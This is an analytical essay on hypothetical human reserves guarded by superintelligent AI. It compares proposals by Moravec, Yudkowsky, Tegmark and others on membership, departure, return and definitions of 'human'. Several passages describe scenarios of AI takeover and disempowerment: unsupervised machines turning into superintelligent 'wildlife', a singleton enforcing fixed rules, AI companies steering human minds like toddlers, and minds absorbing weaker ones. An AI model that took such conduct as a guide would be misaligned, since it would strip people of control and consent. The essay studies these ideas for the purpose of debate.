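# Who belongs in a human reserve, and who may leave it

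## The reserve, its guardian and the people at its boundary

A human reserve is a territory that its founders set aside for biological humans, with rules that keep other kinds of mind out or restrict what they may do there. The territory might be an island, a continent or the whole Earth. No such reserve exists. The idea comes from writing about what could happen after people build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. In some versions such an AI, the guardian, enforces the boundary on its own authority. The reserve's members are the people who have a right under its rules to live there and be protected.

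People have proposed reserves for different reasons. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online post, recommends one so that people can think clearly about the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, wanted people who turn themselves into powerful machines to do so away from Earth, which they might otherwise damage by accident. A third motive is conservation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that delays superintelligence until 2040, would turn 99% of the world into historic and nature preserves by 2036 while the robot economy moves into space. The plan covers land but leaves open how people fit into it. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a reply to the scenario, asks who would decide which places to preserve and what would happen to residents who refuse to sell.

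A reserve could also arise without humans planning it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs that care about humanity only a little, and compares them with humans who come across a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. In this scenario, humans keep a small share of the world indefinitely but do not decide the terms.

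All of these proposals assume that superintelligence will arrive. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should build it, and on that view no guardian is needed.

### What a guardian adds to a border

States already police their borders, but with a good deal of leeway. People overstay their visas, officers make exceptions, courts overturn deportations, and someone expelled from one country may find asylum in another. A guardian could remove most of that leeway.

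A reserve's guardian would first have to detect intruders. Moravec pictured cheap superhuman robots serving as "sleepless sentries, prescient detectives". In a reserve, they might be looking for something inside a skull or on a chip, where a border officer could not see it. Near-perfect detection would stop a dangerous intruder, but it would also end the quiet toleration that lets awkward cases stay where they are.

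The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts advanced AIs by how they take instructions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A guardian is a sovereign because it decides for itself what to do. The term refers to independence rather than strength, so an AI that did an ordinary office job without waiting for orders would also be a sovereign.

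A reserve could instead use a genie, which would carry out the rulings a board of humans made on each case. *Superintelligence 15* notes that such oversight is slow and requires humans to be available. A sovereign could also describe its plans before acting on them, but this does little good if the AI has misunderstood what people value without detecting the error, because the same AI would write the summary that the humans check.

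A guardian may also have no rival. Bostrom calls this a singleton, which *What is lock in* explains as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A member expelled by a singleton has no neighbouring state to turn to. If the guardian is one power among several, other AIs or governments could take the person in or press for better treatment. Proposals for a reserve need to specify which kind of guardian it would have, because the same expulsion rule is much harsher under a singleton.

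Whether anyone could appeal depends on the design. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* sketches how an institution might enforce a constitution indefinitely using artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at mental work generally. The founders align the AGI to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement, and they give it the power to enforce it. They store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their views as decisive, instead of relying on a Supreme Court as the United States does now.

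Later judges can interpret an old text in light of later opinions, but the stored original reflects only its founders' opinions. A member whom the guardian misclassified might get the facts rechecked, but one who thought the rule itself unjust would have nobody to persuade. The guardian can enforce the rules without also deciding what they mean, so founders could avoid this problem by writing a human court or an amendment procedure into the constitution and ordering the guardian to obey it.

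The guardian's task matters as much as its power. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and in several of them an AI rules or guards humans. The "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as needed to prevent a second superintelligence, and people who have merged with machines live freely under it. The "benevolent dictator" runs society by strict rules that most people accept. The "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals. A gatekeeper would have little reason to inspect anyone's brain implant, but a guardian ordered to keep the population biologically human would have to inspect them all.

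### Changed people, copied people and digital minds

Enhancement raises a person's capacities beyond what treating an illness requires. The brain implants now in use are treatments. In October 2025 surgeons in London fitted one made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, in a man with motor neurone disease, which gradually destroys muscle control. The next day he moved a computer cursor by thought, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. By early 2026 the company had reached 21 patients and was planning high-volume production, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push for High Volume*. A healthy office worker who had a similar device fitted to write three times as fast would be enhancing herself.

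An upload is a mind that has been copied or transferred from a human brain and runs on a computer. Nobody can make one yet. If it became possible, a clinic could scan a retired teacher's brain in minute detail and start a program that remembers her pupils' names. The teacher would still be alive in the clinic unless the scan destroyed her brain. Philosophers disagree about whether she would survive in the program.

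Once a mind is software, its owner can copy it or run it faster. The teacher's upload might be running as one copy on Monday and forty by Friday, each teaching a different class and remembering the same childhood. It may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, but whoever keeps the register of members would have to choose one answer.

"Digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether it is an upload or something engineers built from scratch, such as an AI tutor with a mind of its own. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), an expert survey, counted only minds that have conscious experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for wellbeing, which made the answers comparable. A guardian applying the same definition at a border would have to establish whether each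 arrival was conscious before it knew which rule to use.

Some digital minds could be what *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, so a reserve that shared its income by need could leave little for its human members.

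### Four things that the word "human" runs together

A rule such as "only humans may live here" looks as if it asks one question. It touches on at least four.

Moral status is the most basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having it if the entity matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status if there is a reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. Digital minds are a harder case. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes minds that have strong desires but lack many conscious experiences, and notes a significant debate over whether desires alone would ground strong claims. A reserve's rules can be right or wrong about an entity's moral status, but they cannot confer or remove it.

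Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, and legislators can grant it in parts. Moravec points out that a corporation can own property and make contracts, yet it has no right to life, and competitors or courts may end its existence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects digital people to have no legally protected rights by default. It sees a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights would give them legitimate power and so make a takeover easier.

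The right to live in the reserve is also a separate matter, and so is a share of its income. If machines do most of the work, members may live on a payment from the machine economy. *AI 2040* proposes a citizen dividend of $1 million a year that grows to $10 million by 2040, according to the podcast episode *How We Get Through the Singularity Without Losing Control*. If membership came with payments that large, a person thinking of leaving might mind losing the income far more than losing the land.

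In the Gulf oil states, which Moravec takes as a model for life on automated wealth, living in the country already does not entitle a person to a share of its income. Citizens receive that share, while foreign workers live alongside them and do much of the labour.

| | Moral status | Legal personhood | Right to live there | Share of public income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading company | No | Yes, in part | Does not apply | No |
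| A pet dog | Yes | No | Only through its owner | No |
| A foreign worker in an oil state | Yes | Yes | While the permit lasts | No |
| A former citizen drawing a state pension abroad | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A reserve could treat a leaver like the pensioner in the last row, who has lost the right of residence but kept everything else. Moravec's rule would take away legal standing, income, the vote and residence together. A reserve does not have to do that, and taking away each one needs its own justification.

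### One family at the boundary

A reserve needs rules on membership, departure, return and inheritance, and all of them could affect a single family. Four groups are likely to test these rules: members who enhance themselves, children, members who want to upload their minds, and digital minds that want to enter.

Suppose Ruth, a member of the reserve, has motor neurone disease. Surgeons give her an implant so that she can type by thought, and nobody objects. Some years later the manufacturer updates the software. Ruth now drafts letters faster than her healthy neighbours and never forgets an appointment, although she has had no second operation and did not ask for the change. The guardian needs a membership rule to decide whether she has crossed a line. The rule must specify whether to judge her by the device, which is the same, by her abilities, which have changed, or by her reason for having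 the implant, which was medical. It must also specify whether, if she is over the limit, she can switch the new features off and stay.

Her son Owen wants to upload. The departure rule determines whether he may, at what age, after how long a wait and with what money. A severance payment would give him resources in exchange for his entitlements as a member. Permission alone would be a weak exit right, because he also needs somewhere to go and the means to live there. If the scan destroys his brain, he leaves permanently. If it does not, a man with Owen's body and memories wakes up in the clinic, still unenhanced, while the upload starts running elsewhere. If the guardian then removed "Owen" from the register, it would expel the man in the clinic, who had not changed.

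Suppose Owen had moved outside some years before the scan and had a daughter, Tess, there. She is biologically unaltered, has never seen the reserve and did not choose to live outside it. A rule based on biology would admit her, but one based on birthplace would not. Under a rule based on descent, the answer may depend on whether Owen was still a member when she was born. Children born inside, by contrast, grow up under limits they never agreed to, and if their parents leave, someone must decide whether they go too.

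When his mother Ruth's illness gets worse, Owen asks to come back. He is now a digital mind at the boundary, in the same queue as minds that engineers built from scratch, which have no relatives inside. The return rule might allow him a video call or a week's visit in a rented robot body. It might require him to return to a biological body, if that ever becomes possible. If he has copied himself, both copies will want to see her.

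Ruth dies and leaves a house. Tess wants to live in it, Owen wants to rent it out, and Owen's copy claims half. The reserve could let Owen inherit the value of the house without the right to enter it, or let Tess own a home that she may not occupy. Nobody doubts that Tess matters morally or that the law should recognise her, so only her residence and income are in dispute. Owen may also have to argue that he matters morally and that the law should recognise him.

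No guardian has ruled on a family like this one, so all the evidence is indirect. Published proposals record what their authors want, and the AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. Philosophical argument can show that a rule contradicts itself or leads to conclusions its supporters would reject. Nationality law, religious communities that members can leave, and protected peoples that decide who belongs to them all provide rules that have been tested in practice, though human officials applied those rules and humans could change them. Surveys record what people now say about choices nobody has faced, and population arithmetic can show how quickly numbers would grow at assumed rates.

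## What published proposals say about membership and departure

Moravec gives the most detailed exit rules in these proposals, in about half a paragraph of an 8,500-word article. Other authors wrote even less. Most of them wanted to work out how to build a safe AI or what to do with the rest of the universe, and they discussed the people who stay on Earth only in passing. Interpreting the proposals therefore depends heavily on single phrases, and several questions that Ruth's family would raise have no answer in them.

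### Moravec's escape clause

Moravec sets his rules in about 2050, when robots do nearly all the work. Governments tax the robot companies to fund a pension and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. People scatter from the big cities into small "tribes". Some tribes imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do today, and others try out new ways of being human.

On Moravec's Earth, humans vote on the laws and robots have no vote. The companies' designers build those laws into the companies' motives, so that the companies don't want to cheat. If a robot or company goes wrong anyway, "police" clauses lead the others, rather than a single AI guardian, to act against it together by withholding services or using force. A member who thought the rules unjust could campaign to change them, which would be impossible under a singleton enforcing a fixed constitution. But Moravec also expects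 companies that compete for customers to model human minds closely and steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", which would weaken this safeguard.

Moravec's system limits enhancement because it keeps robot companies safe by building the law into them. A person who moved into an expandable robot body would have a robot's powers without that built-in law. He considers outlawing such conversions but rejects the idea because some people would convert in secret, which could lead to "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. He also rejects having no limit, because of the danger to Earth.

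His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants "major growth or robotic conversion" must give up legal standing as a human being, and with it the protection of the companies' police, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive enough money to set up "a comfortable space homestead". Earth's law no longer applies to them, and people on Earth will neither help them nor interfere.

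Moravec gives no figures for the bounds. He lists pacemakers, artificial hearts and hearing aids alongside night-vision devices as early hints of enhancement, so he does not separate treatment from enhancement. A machine part alone would presumably not disqualify anyone. Ruth could probably keep her implant, but Owen would have to leave. Travel does not trigger the clause, because members can buy luxury trips anywhere in the solar system. Moravec does not consider an unaltered person who wants to settle on Mars permanently.

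Moravec adds that voters might "permit a small hedging of bets". One copy of the person, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", would remain on Earth, and the voters would subsidise the emigration of a bolder copy. He repeated the idea almost word for word in a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He does not explain why the copy that stays should be modified, but one likely reason is that an unmodified copy would still want to leave and could then claim a second severance payment.

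The hedge might appeal to Owen if he wanted to leave but worried about his mother. Ruth would still have a son at home, though he would have lost interest in a plan he had talked about for years. He would have agreed to this beforehand, but his contentment afterwards would be poor evidence that the rule was fair, because the procedure had removed the wish that might have made him complain. Whether the Owen who left is the same person who walked into the clinic is a further question.

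Moravec gives no rule on whether those who leave may return. Return should be technically possible, since he expects robot physicians to be able to rebuild living humans from "fragments or digital recordings". A leaver who regretted the move could send a recording of himself home and ask for a biological body within the limits. Moravec does not discuss who would decide on such a request, though his promise of no further help from home suggests a complete separation. He also thinks the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence against threats from space.

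Children who grow up on this Earth would eventually have the pension from birth. Moravec sets no minimum age for using the escape clause and does not mention the children of people who leave.

### What happens to people who leave late

Moravec uses "Exes" for both people who leave Earth and company divisions in space whose parent firms on Earth have failed. Exes continually redesign themselves, and they develop faster than anyone on Earth because space is less restricted and more competitive. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours will probably be "eaten", meaning that a stronger one takes over its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this may be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving. A few might escape beyond the solar system, and others might agree terms with an established Ex before they leave, much as graduating students meet recruiters.

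The same exit right would therefore be worth less every year. If Exes double their resources annually and the severance payment never changes, someone who leaves ten years after the first Exes would start with about a thousandth of what those Exes have by then, and someone who leaves after twenty years with about a millionth. Members would have a reason to leave before they were sure they wanted to, and a girl born in the reserve in 2100 could leave only on far worse terms than her grandparents could have. Voters could raise the payment in step with growth outside, but Earth's slower economy would soon be unable to afford it.

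These passages caused an argument on a mailing list for futurists. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quoted them from Moravec's 1999 book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, and found the prospect of absorption disturbing. Atkins (2001) replied under the same title that none of the quotations showed Exes lurking in orbit to destroy newcomers, and that Moravec left room for contracts and other agreements. The 1993 article partly supports Atkins's objection. Moravec expects Exes to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger, and he thinks a reputation for decency would be valuable to such long-lived beings. But a newcomer would have no court to enforce a contract against something the size of a planet, and the severance payment covers a home but not protection.

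The 1999 book kept the rule that any human who decides to go "ex" has to leave Earth, according to Dewdney's review, *We, robots?* (1999). Booklist (1998) described Earth as "preserved as a nature refuge". In the passages that Fehlinger quotes, some ex-humans spend their severance pay on fast starships and head off in an unexpected direction, too small to be worth chasing. Even that might not save them in the long run. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair prints an extract from an earlier unfinished book in which an expanding computer intelligence absorbs "early Exes in outbound starships", though they may carry on as simulations inside it without noticing.

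Moravec is also blunter in the book about the people who stay, writing that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" because something that evolved among the Exes will eventually come back to Earth. He had given a similar warning in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions. In that scenario, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, where the machines become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that plunders the local materials. His synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, describes "tame" superintelligences that protect people "for a while" and a comfortable retirement "before we fade away".

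So Moravec's Earth is more a temporary refuge than a permanent one. A member who turned down the escape clause could live safely and pleasantly for decades or centuries, but her descendants might later meet the same Exes without having chosen to.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

A guardian with much wider reach appears in the early work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on safe AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a friendly superintelligence that acts as "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". He calls it the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a computer for its users. It would let people do as they liked with what they owned and stop them from coercing anyone else.

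Yudkowsky wants a single Sysop because he sees two dangers in having many independent AIs. If each AI governed its own community, sooner or later one would turn out to be an aggressor and swallow everyone not defended by another superintelligence. If every community had perfect defences, a ruler could torture trillions of captive minds behind them and no one could get in to help. Yudkowsky calls such a place a "hell polis". In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a polis is a computer that houses a whole society of uploads.

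Once the Sysop was in place, everyone then alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, stay on "Old Earth", or stay for now and think about it. None of the other proposals spells out that third option. The Solar System would be divided into six billion shares because that was the number of people alive when the proposal was written. By mass, each share would be about a third of Ceres, the largest asteroid, although nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium from the Sun.

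Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Earth would become a reserve only if people wanted one. He reasons that Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, so if at least that fraction of humanity stays behind, it seems fair to let them have the planet. The fraction is about three millionths, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough to claim the whole Earth. If a billion people stayed, each would have about one 55,000th of the matter that an uploader received, and Yudkowsky does not say whether they could claim any of the difference.

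Yudkowsky calls the people who stay "pedestrians", a word he borrowed for someone who keeps to human limits and twentieth-century technology when other choices are available. Pedestrians are slow, but they "still have rights", and nobody may harm them. Membership depends on what a person chooses, and Yudkowsky describes no inspection of bodies or brains. The Sysop would stay on Earth, he hopes unobtrusively, to prevent such things as one resident assimilating the others or building an AI on a home computer to torment it. People could do anything with the matter they controlled, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would have no reason to block the software update to Ruth's implant.

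Owen would be much richer as an upload under Yudkowsky's Sysop than on one of Moravec's homesteads. The Sysop would protect him from stronger minds, and he would remain under its rules wherever he went, even after leaving Earth. Under Moravec's proposal, anyone who leaves Earth gives up both the law and the protection that came with it.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky proposes that the Sysop divide the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time. Software minds can copy themselves so quickly that if the Sysop divided it again for each newcomer, humanity might copy itself into poverty within three subjective seconds. Anyone who later created a new citizen would have to give that citizen at least a minimum living space. This might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri.

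The footnote's rule works for uploads, who have a share to give from. Parents on Old Earth chose to stay instead of taking a share, and they may have nothing comparable to give. Yudkowsky does not say whether a baby born there counts as a new citizen under this rule, whether she could upload as an adult, or what she would receive if she did. If the offer was open only to people alive at the start, her family's choice to stay before she was born would have deprived her of a fortune.

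Yudkowsky calls all this his personal opinion. He expects a friendly AI to choose a Sysop arrangement because of the facts as he understands them, and to choose something else if he has the facts wrong.

### Objections from the mailing lists

In March 2001 Fehlinger asked whether a person could leave the Sysop by taking full control of some computing hardware, splitting off a private universe and never dealing with the Sysop again. Fehlinger also asked whether a friend could come too, and whether all the Sysop's clients could decide unanimously to leave. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, addressed a different worry, about what would happen if the Sysop began to fail over an immense span of time. If a catastrophe were severe enough to break the arrangement, the AI would stop acting as Sysop and people could leave in a "lifeboat" without it. Torture might then return to the universe,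 but he was assuming that the alternative was extinction.

His message does not answer Fehlinger's questions about ordinary times. His reasons for having a Sysop suggest that a lone person could not leave it, because a private universe beyond its reach could contain a hell polis. A unanimous departure is harder to rule out because nobody present would object, although people born later in the new universe would have had no say.

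Another critic, Eugen Leitl, objected to the resources the Sysop would use as well as to its power. He called it a despot and argued that it would need something like a warden for every person, each smarter than the smartest being it watched. The wardens would have to model the whole world to predict what each action might lead to. Leitl estimated that this would take about 90% of all available resources.

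Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, replied that perfect prediction was unnecessary because most violations would involve interfering with someone else's private property and would be easy to detect. He also thought people would feel much freer when nobody could threaten their lives. If the Solar System could hold 10^52 bytes, citizens would still have 10^51 under Leitl's figure, a loss that Yudkowsky thought would feel more like 2% than 90%.

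Whether it would feel like 2% depends on what people wanted the resources for. One upload with a vast estate might not notice the difference. But if every new citizen needs a fixed minimum, a tenth of the resources supports a tenth as many citizens. The property test also works better for theft and assault than for upbringing. Parents on Old Earth who raised a daughter never to think about uploading would pass it, because they would not have interfered with anything she owned.

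Leitl also raised the possibility that the guardian would shape people's minds so that they never wanted to do harm. Yudkowsky called this "pure evil" and unnecessary, and said it would count against the whole scenario. Moravec's voters would come close to this by letting a person stay on condition that their desires were changed, though that person would at least have agreed to it.

### Tegmark's zones, sectors and zoo

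Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes possible futures without recommending any of them as a plan for a reserve, but several imply rules for one. In the "libertarian utopia", as Conn summarises it, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect property rights. Tegmark divides this world into human-only, mixed and machine zones.

With a mixed zone next door, leaving would be much less drastic than in Moravec's account. Owen could upload, live a few kilometres away and have his mother visit. The human-only zone would depend on its residents keeping their land. If wealthy machines offered enough money, owners might sell plot by plot, and the zone could shrink without anyone breaking a rule.

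The "egalitarian utopia" avoids that problem by abolishing property. Humans, cyborgs and uploads share one society and have a guaranteed income. An upload who still received that income would not need a severance payment, and Owen and his copy would not have to settle who owns the house.

The "benevolent dictator" scenario offers a choice of sectors, each with its own way of life. Shortform's *PDF Summary: Life 3.0* describes what appears to be this scenario as a set of paradises to suit every taste, where a person "could move to a new one at any time". This right to move is generous, but the same AI makes the strict rules in every sector, so, as with the Sysop, moving does not take anyone out of its power.

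The "zookeeper" decides who belongs, since it keeps only some humans, and no one asks them whether they want to stay. A well-fed population behind a secure boundary would look much the same in a reserve as in a zoo. One of the clearest differences would be that people in the reserve had a usable way out.

### Sanctuary for everyone alive, or for humans only

*Sanctuary for Humans* argues that fear for their own survival biases people who are planning the rest of the universe, and compares this to reasoning "with a gun pointed at your head". It proposes that before anyone decides what to do with the rest, people promise to wall off the Earth or the whole Solar System. The author thinks this is a very small sacrifice, because there may be a septillion star systems and this would use up one.

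The post describes its beneficiaries in two different ways. It proposes sanctuary for "all currently alive humans", and later proposes reserving the place forever "for humans and humans only". A promise to everyone alive on a certain date creates a closed list. Anyone born later would be excluded, and if people kept dying at the ages they do now, the list would be empty in little more than a century. A place for humans only would also include all later generations.

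The two descriptions also differ on people who change. Owen is alive when the author makes the promise, so he is on the list and could argue that uploading does not remove him. But if the place is for humans only, the guardian might turn him away at the boundary, depending on whether an upload counts as human under the rules. The author does not define "human" and gives no rule about leaving or returning.

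The post's purpose favours including children. Many parents care at least as much about their children's fate as about their own survival. If the promise covered only people already alive, a couple hoping to have a baby would still have a strong reason to distrust any future without humans, and the bias the author wants to remove would remain. But including children means the sanctuary has to last as long as there are descendants, and its population could grow. According to the appendix, virtual humans may need fewer resources per person, and a future full of them could be thousands or millions of times better if numbers matter. By that standard, each extra biological human in the sanctuary uses resources that might otherwise support more virtual humans, although the limit of one star system caps the total.

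Commenters on the post discuss what individuals should receive if the rest of the universe were shared out. One points out that if 0.1% of people want to create something that 95% strongly oppose, such as tortured copies of a politician, a system of private shares lets them do it. Moravec's homesteaders would have that freedom, which Yudkowsky designed the Sysop to deny. A commenter also questions whether most people could manage a share of a galaxy. In reply, someone suggests that people should not lose their claim because they cannot use it at first, and that they could rent out computing power until they needed it. A severance payment could work the same way, with the leaver drawing an income from a fund and taking control of it later.

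### The missing rules

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has no membership or exit rule to compare with these.

Moravec's article, Yudkowsky's account of the Sysop and *Sanctuary for Humans* have no rule on return and set no age at which a young person may decide to leave. All three mainly describe an adult who decides once whether to go or stay. That description does not fit Owen, who comes back to the boundary years later because Ruth is ill, or Tess, who was born outside.

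Founders could ban return without meaning to if they forget to mention former members. A human border officer with no instructions about them might let Owen through to see his dying mother, but a guardian ordered to keep out everyone except members would probably treat him like any other outsider.

In the table, "No rule" means that the proposal does not address the point. A dash marks a point that the reviews, quotations and summaries of Moravec's 1999 book and *Life 3.0* do not settle, though the books themselves may.

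| Proposal | Who may live there | Who may leave, and with what | Who may return | What happens to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | People who stay "within broad human bounds" | Anyone who gives up human legal standing; money for a space homestead | No rule | A pension from birth on Earth; no rule for leavers' children |
| Moravec's *Robot*, 1999 | — | Anyone who becomes an Ex; severance pay, which might buy a fast starship | — | — |
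| Yudkowsky's Sysop, 2001 | Anyone alive at the start who chooses to stay | Anyone alive at the start; an upload and a six-billionth of the Solar System | No rule | Creators must give new citizens a minimum living space; no specific rule for births on Earth |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia, 2017 | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, across three kinds of zone | — | — | — |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator, 2017 | People in a choice of sectors | Apparently anyone, to another sector at any time | — | — |
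| Tegmark's zookeeper, 2017 | The humans whom the AI keeps | — | — | — |
| *Sanctuary for Humans*, for those "currently alive" | Everyone alive at the time of the promise | No rule | No rule | The promise leaves out anyone born later |
| *Sanctuary for Humans*, for "humans only" | All humans, with no definition of "human" | No rule | No rule | Human children qualify |

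## Tests for who counts as an unenhanced human

Moravec put no figures on his "broad human bounds", and *Sanctuary for Humans* leaves "human" undefined. A guardian could enforce neither phrase without deciding for itself what it meant. Founders who wanted to settle the matter beforehand could write a test, and there are at least seven candidates:

1. Unmodified genome. Nobody has deliberately changed the person's DNA, and the person has not inherited a deliberate change.
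2. Human descent. The person has two human genetic parents.
3. Biological brain. Living brain cells do the person's thinking.
4. Capacity ceiling. The person scores below a fixed limit on every ability the reserve measures, such as memory or speed of reasoning.
5. No self-copying. The person cannot make a second running copy of their own mind.
6. Closed list. The person was alive on a set date, or descends from somebody who was.
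7. Declared choice. The person has formally declared that they want to live as an unenhanced human.

Seven people at the boundary would get different answers. One is a girl whose parents had a clinic repair a disease mutation when she was an embryo. Ruth has her implant but not yet the software update. A man with a brain disease has had his neurons replaced one by one with artificial ones that do the same work. Owen has come back as an upload, and a clinic has grown a body from his old cells and written his mind into its living brain. A woman had gene therapy that improved her memory, and doctors later reversed it. A mathematician was born with a memory above the ceiling. A man with a severe cognitive disability cannot understand or make the declaration.

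The table assumes that the girl's parents are on the list and that everyone who can make the declaration has made it.

| | Unmodified genome | Human descent | Biological brain | Capacity ceiling | No self-copying | Closed list | Declared choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child from an edited embryo | Out | In | In | In | In | In | In when old enough |
| Therapeutic implant | In | In | In | In | In | In | In |
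| Neurons replaced one by one | In | In | In at first, out at the end | In | Depends on whether a machine can read the artificial neurons | In | In |
| Upload in a newly grown body | In | Unclear | In | In | Depends on whether a file remains | Unclear | In |
| Enhancement removed | Out | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Naturally above the ceiling | In | In | In | Out | In | In | In |
| Severe cognitive disability | In | In | In | In | In | In | Out |

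Only Ruth clearly passes all seven tests, so founders who required them all would turn away most of these people. They would admit everyone if passing any one test were enough.

### The errors each test makes

Whether a result is an error depends on what the reserve is for. Founders who wanted to preserve an unedited gene pool would exclude the girl on purpose, while those who wanted to protect ordinary people from much more powerful neighbours would have no reason to fear her. Safety is the main concern in both Moravec's article and *Sanctuary for Humans*, so it is the standard here.

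By that standard the genome test excludes too many people. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a boy born in 2024 with a rare and potentially fatal metabolic disorder. Doctors in Philadelphia changed a single letter of DNA in his liver cells, so the test would exclude him. Founders could limit the test to heritable changes, which would admit him but still exclude the girl, even if her repaired gene were identical to the one her neighbour was born with. Either version would also admit someone with untouched DNA and a very powerful brain implant.

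Reversing an edit would not help under this test, because the reversal is another deliberate change to DNA. The question may arise in practice. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue in *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) that new molecular methods for reversing edits weaken the case against heritable editing. A test that looked only at a person's present DNA would readmit a family that had reversed its edit. But the guardian would then have to distinguish an edited DNA letter from a natural mutation, and the two can be identical.

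Human descent is too weak a test because it excludes hardly anyone. Those of Moravec's Exes who began as people had two human parents, so they would pass however powerful they had become. The definition also contains the word "human", so the reserve's founders would have to name a starting generation, such as everyone born before the first edited child.

Owen's new body is a harder case because it is a clone of his old one. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) argues that a clone has a single genetic parent, the donor. It also quotes the population geneticist Richard Lewontin, who regarded the donor as an earlier child of the same mother and father. If Lewontin is right, Ruth is the mother of Owen's new body and it passes. Otherwise Owen is its only parent and it fails. Neither answer helps the guardian assess Owen's mind, because a mind has no genetic parents.

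The biological brain test does best on these cases. Under it, the girl, the mathematician and the man with the disability can stay, and Owen can come home if anyone ever learns to make such a body. But it only separates biological minds from digital ones, so a woman whose parents had edited her genes to make her think ten times as fast as anyone else would pass too.

A capacity ceiling measures power more directly, but it would expel the mathematician for an ability he was born with. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, points out that academic mathematicians and professional basketball players are already far above average. Founders could set the ceiling just above the best natural performance, but then everyone could enhance themselves up to that level, and people over the limit might do badly on purpose when tested. Adding a minimum capacity would exclude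 the man with the disability. Charo, in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, similarly rejects capacities as the basis of human dignity because unconscious and mentally ill people would then have none.

The copying test is meant to exclude people like the teacher's upload, who could go from one person to forty within a week. It does not cover any other kind of power. It would need careful wording, because once clinics can scan brains, anybody could pay for a copy. Founders would therefore have to exclude only people who can copy themselves without such help. In Owen's case, the guardian would need to be sure that nobody had kept his file. A cloned baby would pass, since cloning copies the body's genes and the child develops its own mind.

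A closed list is the easiest test to administer, and some protected peoples have used lists and descent to decide who belongs to them. It wrongly excludes almost no one in the table because changes to a person don't affect their membership. But it would wrongly exclude anyone left off the original register, along with all their descendants, and it would keep a member who had made himself superintelligent. It also doesn't help decide between Owen and his copy when both claim the same entry.

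Declared choice would admit anyone who made the declaration, sincerely or not, including a digital mind built from scratch. It would exclude the man with the disability and every small child unless somebody could declare on their behalf. Yudkowsky could let people choose to be pedestrians because his Sysop would stop anyone from harming them.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The man with the artificial neurons passes the biological brain test at first and later fails it, and it is hard to say when the result changes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A clinic that replaced 24 million a day would need about ten years to replace them all, and it would never change more than 0.03% of his brain in a single day. Each day's treatment would leave his memories and opinions the same.

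A man whose neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial ones is plainly a member at the start. Replacing one neuron surely cannot change that. But if no single replacement can, he is still a member when the last living neuron has gone. The argument also works in reverse. If a man with a wholly artificial brain is not a member, and restoring one living neuron cannot make him one, then a man with an untouched brain is not a member either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the old version is about how many grains of sand make a heap.

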